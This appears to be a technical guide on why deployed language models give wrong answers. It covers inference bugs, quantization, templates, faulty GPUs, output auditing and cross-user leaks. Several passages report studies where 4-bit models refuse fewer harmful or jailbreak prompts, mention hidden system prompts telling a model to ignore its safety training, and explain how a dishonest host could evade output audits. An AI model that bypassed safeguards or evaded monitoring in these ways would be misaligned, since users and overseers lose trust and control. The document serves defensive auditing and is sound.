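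The earliest bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's router started sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short prompts. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

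That share is so high because each user sends many messages. If 1% of requests were misrouted independently, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. A user sent to the wrong server was therefore likely to stay there, while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix didn't reach Amazon's platform until September 18.

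On August 25, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled back the change. The software developer Simon Willison estimated from an earlier company notice that the disruption to Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

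### The compiler bug, step by step

The remaining bug was in XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when they should always have chosen it. Engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch between number formats. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32. By default, XLA may convert some operations to FP32 to save time, so two operations could hold slightly different values for the same token. In a simplified example, one operation finds that the highest token probability is 0.4010 in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens that reach this value. If the second operation works in BF16, it rounds the same token's probability to 0.4004 and discards the token it should keep.

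In August 2025, engineers found this cause, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The new code went live on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, an operation that quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may get some of the least probable of them wrong. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

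The bug was hard to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Because batch size depends on traffic, some users may have seen quality change with how busy the service was. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which can be true even if those users were right about what they saw.

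Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code on September 4. It rolled back Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug. It also rolled back Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug in that model. It then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to FP32.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, then releases them to a small "canary" group first. These checks did not catch the bugs in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may leave the final score unchanged. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

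Random variation in a benchmark score can easily hide a fault. On a 1,000-question benchmark with an average score of 80%, the standard deviation between runs can be as high as 1.3 points. A fault that hits 0.8% of requests affects about eight questions, so it lowers the score by at most about 0.8 points. A routing error doesn't show up at all if engineers send the benchmark straight to a correctly configured server.

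User reports were hard to interpret too. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. By contrast, another routing mistake in December 2025 dropped requests instead of sending them to the wrong servers. Anthropic announced an investigation within six minutes and restored service after 78 minutes (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2025).

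InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a reaction from the engineer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic tests of single functions) and complained that Anthropic's answer was simply more evaluations. He has a point about the sampler. Top-k has one right answer, which an ordinary processor can calculate, so testing it doesn't require a benchmark. But this bug depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k by itself might well have passed. The test would have to run inside the full compiled program, at the batch sizes used in production.

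Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

Answers can also get worse while the model and the inference engine stay the same. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

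- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it shipped code to delete Claude's older reasoning from a conversation after an hour's idleness. The code should have done this once but did it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on with tasks without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
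- On April 16, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no loss, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, who were often running a different version from the public one. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). It also plans to release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period.

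### Compressed weights

Operators also alter models on purpose. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and gives each group 16 evenly spaced values. If a group's weights run from −0.08 to 0.07, the permitted values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. Each group also needs a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, so the total is 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. A model of 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB to about 39 GB and fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

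A compressed model can still write good answers but refuse fewer harmful requests, so checking answer quality alone is not enough. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, measured quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose main quality score had risen by 8.5 points. Language models did the scoring, but a second one matched about 90% of the labels, and its results did not overturn any of the nine cases.

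Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit versions and found changes in both directions. In one test, the model had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, but the automatic judge missed many replies that had begun to comply when they hit the length limit. Kaya read a sample and estimated the increase at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.

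The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them and the original with 45.0%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

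To find out why the models moved in different directions, Kaya built copies with artificial errors as large as the real rounding errors. Shuffled or random errors shifted behaviour both ways and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and doubling them increased it. So the direction depends on the particular rounding errors in a build, and two 4-bit builds of one model can behave differently. This may be why the studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B compressed with AWQ: refusals fell by 23 points in Kadadekar's test, while compliance barely moved in Kaya's. (They used different prompts as well.)

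Kaya also shows that a common technical check, comparing the probabilities the two models assign to reference text, can miss the problem. When the errors were half their real size, Llama's probabilities were almost the same as the original's, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower.

Less compression looks safer. In Kaya's study, no 8-bit build changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Among Kadadekar's builds in the GGUF file format, those with five bits or more changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. An operator with enough memory therefore has good reason to prefer 8 bits. These results may not hold for models ten or a hundred times larger, which could change more or less than these did.

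### Templates, settings and hosts

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. The *chat template* is the code that inserts these markers. If it inserts them incorrectly, the model gets a malformed prompt and may answer badly even though its weights are intact.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows an engineer who tested Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM 0.11.0. The test counted valid tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program such as a web search. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid calls, and vLLM produced 218. The engineer found three causes:

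1. The template needed an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes only options that the template code names explicitly, and this one wasn't named. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model tended to continue the text instead of answering.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list structure. The template expected plain text, so it printed the list, brackets included, into the prompt.
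3. Kimi K2 expects the identifiers of earlier tool calls to follow a fixed format. When the history contained other formats, the model sometimes copied them, and vLLM's parser then crashed and discarded a usable call.

An operator who watched only error rates would have seen little wrong. On vLLM, 3,705 requests ended with the status for a normally finished answer, about 1,000 more than on Moonshot's API. After the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't offered in the request. Moonshot's API prevents these with an "Enforcer", which restricts the model's tokens so that it can call only the tools offered, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

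If the stop token is wrong, the engine doesn't detect that the model has finished its answer, and the model may go on to write the user's next message.

Anyone may host an open model, and the hosts make different choices and mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports frequent complaints about odd benchmark scores for the company's models. Wrong sampling settings caused many of them, so Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. It also found widespread differences between other hosts' results and its own. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in that finding, but it has published most of its tests for anyone to run.

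Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025. Listed prices for the same model tended to be close, but hosts differed more in speed, context length, error handling and the request formats they accepted. A shorter context limit can make answers worse, since a host might cut off the end of a long contract. Li and colleagues run a service that routes requests between hosts, so they benefit from showing that hosts differ. They did not test whether the hosts ran identical weights, which would require statistical tests of the hosts' outputs.

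Safeguards outside the weights are the easiest part to lose. A company may screen prompts and answers with separate filter programs, which people who download the weights don't get. An operator that offers one model by several routes, such as its own API and a partner's cloud, can forget to connect a filter on one of them. Li and colleagues list safety wrappers among the things that vary between hosts but don't measure them. Moonshot's Enforcer is a documented example of the gap, although it controls tool calls, not harmful content. Testing the bare model won't reveal a missing filter, so the operator has to test each route as a user would.

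### Faulty chips and flipped bits

Even a correct build can give wrong answers on a faulty chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses the term *silent data corruption* for incorrect results that a processor produces without indication from the hardware. GPUs have strong protection against errors, but faults in unprotected circuits can still corrupt a calculation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that such faults can look like harmless numerical noise but can also make training diverge. In a served model, a small error like this would be hard to tell from the rounding differences that batching causes.

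An operator can look for faulty GPUs by running the same batch on every GPU of the same type. Healthy GPUs with the same software should return the same bits, so any GPU whose output differs from the rest is suspect. The test works best for permanent faults, because an intermittent fault may not occur during the run.

Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. This attack, called *Rowhammer*, has been known for more than a decade on ordinary processors' memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to carry it out on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced eight flips, and a single one could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56% to 80%. The most damaging flips hit the top bit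 of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format they used, flipping that bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes 655.

Those experiments ran with error correction turned off, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. The usual scheme repairs one flipped bit in a block of memory and detects two, but three flips can make it change the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to read the target's neighbours much more intensively. With error correction off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of workstation card, up to 23,500 times as many as in the earlier attack. At these rates, several flips can land in one block.

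On an A6000 with error correction on, the new attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one disabled the GPU until it was reset. The researchers also used bit flips to take full control of the host computer. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. An intruder with that control could copy or corrupt the model's weights.

The risk depends on the hardware and on who can run programs on it. Lin and colleagues got no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the A100 and H100 data-centre chips. The attacker must also run code on the GPU, which they can't do by sending prompts to a model. The published attack is therefore a small risk for an operator that serves a model on its own data-centre GPUs, but a serious one for somebody who shares affected workstation cards with strangers.

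A surge in corrected memory errors can reveal an attack, but the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026) noted in an advisory to its security contacts that the attack has no CVE, the standard reference number for a software or hardware vulnerability. A scanner that searches for known CVEs will therefore not report it.

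### A release procedure

Several of these faults began with a change that nobody considered a new model release. An operator should record everything that can alter an answer, including the weights, number format, engine and compiler versions, template, stop tokens, sampling defaults, system prompt, filters and routing rules. Changing any of these, or removing an old workaround, should count as a release.

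| What to compare | On which traffic | What stops or reverses the release |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers that reach the model, against those from the developer's template | Saved conversations, including empty messages and tool calls from other systems | Any difference |
| The sampler's top tokens, against an exact calculation | Every batch size in use, inside the full compiled program | A missing most-probable token |
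| Refusal rates of the new build and the tested one | The same harmful, jailbreak and harmless lookalike prompts | A possible shift larger than a limit set in advance |
| Answers and filters on each route | Fixed prompts through every public endpoint, chip type and server pool | A missing filter, or one route clearly worse than the others |
| Stray characters, invalid tool calls and complaints | A small share of real traffic, with the old build running alongside | A clear rise over the old build |
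| Memory errors and results on a fixed batch | Every GPU, at regular intervals | An uncorrectable error or a mismatch, which removes that GPU from service |

For refusals, the operator should compare overall rates and not single answers. In Kaya's study, even 8-bit builds changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rate barely moved. If d is the share of prompts whose verdict changes and n is the number of prompts, the 95% margin of error on the change in the rate is about

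1.96 × √(d/n)

With d at 18%, as for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, 562 prompts give a margin of 3.5 points, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,700. A small test that finds "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves the same. It is better to require the whole interval to stay within the limit. Kaya used a limit of 5 points either way, which seems generous for a model that refuses almost everything it should.

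A canary release, which tests a new version on a small share of real traffic, needs about 375 requests to have a 95% chance of including even one hit by a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. For a fault that affects 0.001%, it needs about 300,000. Someone or something also has to recognize the bad answer. Counting results separately for each server pool helps, because a routing error can affect most of the short requests in one pool but barely change the overall average. Sticky routing is a reason to count affected users as well as affected requests.

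The full set of tests is too slow to run for every small change. Moonshot AI's six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. They range from a five-minute image test to long mathematics problems meant to expose cache bugs and damage from quantization. An operator could compare token numbers, check the filters and test the sampler on every change, and save the long runs for new weights, engines, compilers or chips.

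When complaints rise soon after a change, the operator should reverse the change first and look for the cause afterwards. Anthropic rolled back the sampling code for Sonnet 4 only after an extensive investigation had failed to reproduce the compiler bug on that model. To reverse a change quickly, the operator has to log which build and server pool handled each request and keep the previous build ready to run.

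## Checking served outputs against a trusted copy

Release tests don't show a customer which build answered a particular request, or an operator whether a server has drifted since the release. Both can find out more by comparing served answers with those of a trusted copy, which is the same model run with known settings on a machine the checker controls. Statistical tests can reveal some differences from the text alone, but the checker can test the calculation much more closely if the host also supplies data from inside the model or the random seed behind each answer.

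### From the text alone

Above temperature 0, a model gives varied answers to the same prompt. The checker therefore has to find out whether the host's answers differ from the trusted copy's by more than the copy's answers differ from each other. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard two-sample problem. They draw about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sides. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the text is identical, and then calculate

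distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the host's answers − 2 × average matches between the two groups

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions, two of the host's answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a host answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To estimate how often chance would produce a distance that large, the checker repeatedly draws two samples of answers from the reference model and measures the distance between them. If fewer than 5% of those distances reach 6, the host is probably serving something other than the reference model.

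In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, as did several at Amazon Bedrock. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the reference Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are too old to help anyone choose a host today, but they show that hosts have served altered models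 without telling customers.

The test sends each prompt about ten times, and a dishonest host could look for that pattern and answer those requests with the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. Their method has four steps:

1. The trusted copy generates 100 answers of its own to each prompt.
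2. It scores every answer, including the host's, by how unusual the tokens are. At each position, the copy ranks its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks.
3. The checker finds the host's place among the 100 local scores. An answer that scores higher than 73 of them gets 0.73.
4. If both sides run the same model, these places should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A statistical test measures how uneven they are.

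If the host's model picks unlikely tokens too often, its places will cluster towards 1. In most of the simulations, this test detected substitutes better than the one by Gao and colleagues, including when the host sent only part of the traffic to the substitute. It also did best at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training. But neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of the Gemma and Mistral models.

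On commercial hosts, Zhu and colleagues' test found a difference in at least 96% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita. The rate was 19% for Mistral at Hugging Face and 31% for Gemma at Nebius. They count both as passes, but the rate was only 6% for the same Gemma model on a different local GPU, so Nebius's version could differ slightly. The older test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, it rejected Mistral in 21% of trials.

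A failed test therefore doesn't reveal the cause, which may be harmless. A pass is also limited evidence, especially if the host knows the method. Zhu and colleagues did not test a host that reroutes the prompts most likely to expose it. Both tests usually need a local copy of the model, so they work mainly for open models. Gao and colleagues' method can also compare a service with its own earlier answers, which lets customers of a closed model detect a change, but they can't tell which version was the tested one.

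### Fingerprints from inside the model

A host can give the checker more evidence by recording some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The checker runs the same text through the trusted copy and compares its activations with the recorded ones.

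*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smaller fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. The host multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a few dozen or fewer while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an *AUC* above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a random sample from a faulty server looks more suspicious than one from an honest server, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a harder test, Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

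Either fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model sampled it. A host could write any text, run the right model over it and send genuine fingerprints. The check would therefore miss a broken sampler, or an intruder who changes the words before the host calculates the fingerprints.

A host might save money by generating answers with a much smaller model and then fingerprinting them with the right one. Fingerprinting only requires running the right model over finished text. This is prefill, which is several times cheaper per token than decode. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host gains little by cheating in this way, since it still has to run the full model, but that seems too optimistic.

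### Replaying an answer with the same seed

If the checker knows the seed, it can test the sampling as well. The Gumbel-max method described earlier gives each candidate token i a total

total(i) = z(i)/T + g(i)

where z(i) is its logit, T is the temperature and g(i) is noise generated from the seed. The token with the largest total is the *prescribed* token, and an honest server should return it. Here is an example with three candidates at temperature 1:

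| Token | Logit | Seeded noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The rule prescribes B, even though A is the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR scores the served token by how far its total falls below the prescribed token's. B would score 0, A 0.2 and C 1.7. A served token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets a fixed maximum score. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with the one for trusted servers.

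The checker already has the whole text, so it can feed the prompt and answer through the model together and get the logits for every position in one prefill, without generating the answer again. This also keeps a small difference from spreading. When two servers generate text separately, one different token can change everything after it, but in a replay the checker judges each token given the text that the host served before it.

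Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the hardest one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9993. If the checker can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest batches, the figure is 0.977, and reaching 1.000 takes about 1,000 tokens. Smaller changes need more text. Detecting a KV cache stored in 8-bit numbers took up to 10,000 tokens under the same limit, and the checker could never reliably tell from the average score that a host had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

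The method needs so much text because most tokens provide no evidence. Even when the server used the wrong seed, 76% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens matched the prescribed ones, since one candidate is often much more likely than the rest. With the right seed but 4-bit weights, 92% matched. The method is therefore more useful for checking a server than for checking a single short answer.

Without the seed, the checker can use *cross-entropy*, which measures how improbable the served tokens are under the trusted model. This method needs 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including compression. It is also easy to evade. Compression makes the average token slightly less probable, and Karvonen and colleagues cancelled this effect by slightly lowering the temperature. Cross-entropy then performed barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compressed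 model.

For replay to work, the host must accept a seed for each request and disclose how its sampler works. The seed must be fixed in advance so that the host can't search for one that fits the output. With speculative decoding, the server would also have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or the extra token at the end. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a procedure for this but did not test it.

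At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the checker needs neither the seed nor the host's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

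### Why honest servers mismatch

Suppose the seeded noise for B in the example had been 0.71. The totals for A and B would then be 3.10 and 3.11, and the rule would still pick B. If rounding on the server had raised A's logit by 0.02, A's total would have been 3.12, and the server would have picked A. Its token would then differ from the replay's even though the server had done nothing wrong. Replay makes such differences likely because prefill and decode often add numbers in different orders, even at the same batch size.

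Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often this happens. They replayed 250 honest answers from each of four open models:

| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatch | Answers with a mismatch | Mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
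| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the token mismatch rate of the dense ones. A small numerical change might send a token to different experts and so grow, but four models are too few to establish this as the cause. The models rank differently by the share of answers with a mismatch, partly because their answers differ in length. Qwen3-32B's answers averaged about 450 tokens and Qwen3-30B-A3B's about 280. Mismatches also cluster in some answers. If they were independent, an average of 4.61 per answer would leave only about 1% of answers without one, but about a quarter had none.

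The server handled one request at a time in this experiment, so a busy server with changing batches could have different rates. Hardware and software also affect the results. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all tokens matched when the same type of GPU served and checked them, compared with 97% when an A100 served them and an H200 checked them. With Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, 95% matched, and the differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache. The checker has to decide whether to accept a difference of that size, because no statistical test can determine what the host promised.

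### Using the gap to separate noise from faults

Flagging every mismatch would be useless, since most honest answers from three of the four models contain at least one. The gap between the two largest totals is much more informative, because rounding should change which total is largest only when the two are nearly equal. In all four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched when the gap was narrowest, and fewer than 0.1% did when it was widest.

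Faults can change a token even when the gap is wider. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues report a 99th-percentile token score of 0.24 with an 8-bit KV cache, 1.04 with 4-bit weights and 5.58 with the wrong seed. On honest servers it was zero because fewer than 1% of tokens mismatched.

Counting extreme scores can reveal rare faults that an average misses. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that ignored the model's probabilities 1% of the time and picked one of the top two tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed this bug when the honest servers had different GPU setups. Counting only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. This method should also help with bugs like the one at Anthropic that dropped the most probable token, but only if the replay runs on different software. A checker that used the same faulty compiled code could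 make the same mistake and report a match.

An operator that checks continuously has another problem, because even a rare false alarm will eventually occur. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a rule that raised an alarm at the first very unlikely token, and it flagged at least 98% of honest streams within 250 answers. Their alternative accumulates evidence across answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch above a certain gap, and takes a cautious upper estimate q of that rate. The evidence starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

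1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, which is based on earlier answers, sets the size of the step. If q is 5% and λ is 4, an answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. At an honest rate of exactly 5%, these factors average 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The monitor does this for seven gap widths at once and raises an alarm when the average evidence reaches 200.

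The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those used to measure q. A new engine version, a move to other GPUs or a shift in users' prompts can require a new calibration.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these methods require the checker to run the model, but a *zero-knowledge proof* would not. The host would publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which binds it to those weights without revealing them, and attach to each answer a proof that it ran the committed model correctly. Customers of a closed model could then verify an answer without having the weights. They would still need someone they trust to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model that passed the safety tests.

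These proofs have been too slow for ordinary use. A November 2025 survey by Karvonen and colleagues cites one system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Another needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Repeating both steps for every token in a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks. Later systems may be faster, but to keep up with a service that produces 40 tokens a second, proofs would have to be roughly 100,000 times faster than the first system's.

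### Which check suits whom

A customer of an open model can start by comparing outputs at temperature 0, which requires only a copy of the model and a GPU that can run it. This is good for finding honest mistakes such as a wrong template. If the customer suspects cheating, the rank-based test is better because it uses ordinary prompts at an ordinary temperature. Customers of a closed model can watch for changes over time, but beyond that they have to rely on the operator, an auditor with access to the weights, or attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running.

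An auditor with access to the weights should ask for seeded replay. The auditor should choose the seeds, or have the host commit to them before it receives the prompts, and should sample answers at random from real traffic so that the host can't prepare for the audit. Activation fingerprints also help when the auditor has to judge individual answers, which may be too short for Token-DiFR.

Replay is the obvious method for an operator, who already has the weights, the seeds and the sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues suggest batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most checks, or a few dozen answers of ordinary length. The operator should take a separate batch from each server pool. The same replays can limit how much of the weights an intruder could hide in ordinary answers, as Rinberg and colleagues propose. Replay can't replace the release tests, because if a template error or missing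 filter also affects the trusted copy, the outputs will match perfectly.

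## Keeping one user's data out of another user's request

An answer can also be wrong because the stack mixed up two users' requests. Every layer reuses something, such as network connections, cache blocks or stretches of memory, and it relies on accurate records of what belongs to whom. If a record is wrong, a user may receive text from somebody else's request, which is *disclosure*. Leftover data may also change an answer without putting anything readable in it, which is *contamination*. An operator needs to know which of the two has happened, because after a disclosure it may have to notify the people whose data leaked. (A stranger can also learn things by timing a cache that works correctly, but the faults below are all mistakes by the stack.)

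### Replies sent to the wrong account

The best-documented case, from March 2023, came from a bug outside the model and the inference engine. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, some users saw titles from another active user's chat history, and the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in a stranger's history. During a nine-hour window, the same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, including names, addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people's data reached anyone else, because the recipient had to open a particular account page or a misdirected confirmation email.

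OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database. Its servers reached Redis through a pool of shared connections, each of which worked as a pair of queues. A server put a request in one queue, took the next reply from the other without checking whom it was for, and returned the connection to the pool.

Suppose the server sends a request for Ana's details, and Ana's browser cancels before the reply arrives. The reply still comes and waits on the connection. The next request on that connection is for Ben's details, but the server takes the first reply in the queue, which is Ana's. Usually this kind of mismatch caused an error, and the user had to try again. But if the reply was the type of data the server expected, the user's page showed someone else's details.

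The bug was in redis-py, the open-source library that managed the connections. It did little harm until 1 a.m. on March 20, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancellations. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data matches the user who requested it. That check is the right protection for this layer because it works even if the next bug is somewhere else. Closing a connection after a cancelled request, instead of reusing it, would also be sensible. Chat users often stop an answer halfway, so an operator should expect many cancellations.

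### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Many later headlines about leaked chats describe other kinds of fault. In July 2026, Claude conversations appeared in Google search results, but only ones that users had shared, according to Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026). The share button publishes a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, and Google had indexed some of these pages. A nearly identical problem had earlier exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The AI Incident Database (2025) groups similar reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Qwen, Mistral and Grok.

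Another leak exposed prompts that users had not chosen to share, through a search feature rather than a mix-up between accounts. In September 2025, website owners found whole ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches lead to their sites. Jacobs, in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console*, reports that two analysts traced the prompts to ChatGPT's web search, which had apparently submitted users' text to Google as search terms. OpenAI acknowledged a routing glitch that affected a small number of searches.

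InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI fixed on October 26, 2026. If a logged-in user opened a malicious shared chat, it could run a script in their browser and send their private chats to the attacker. The researchers who found the flaw had tested it only on their own accounts.

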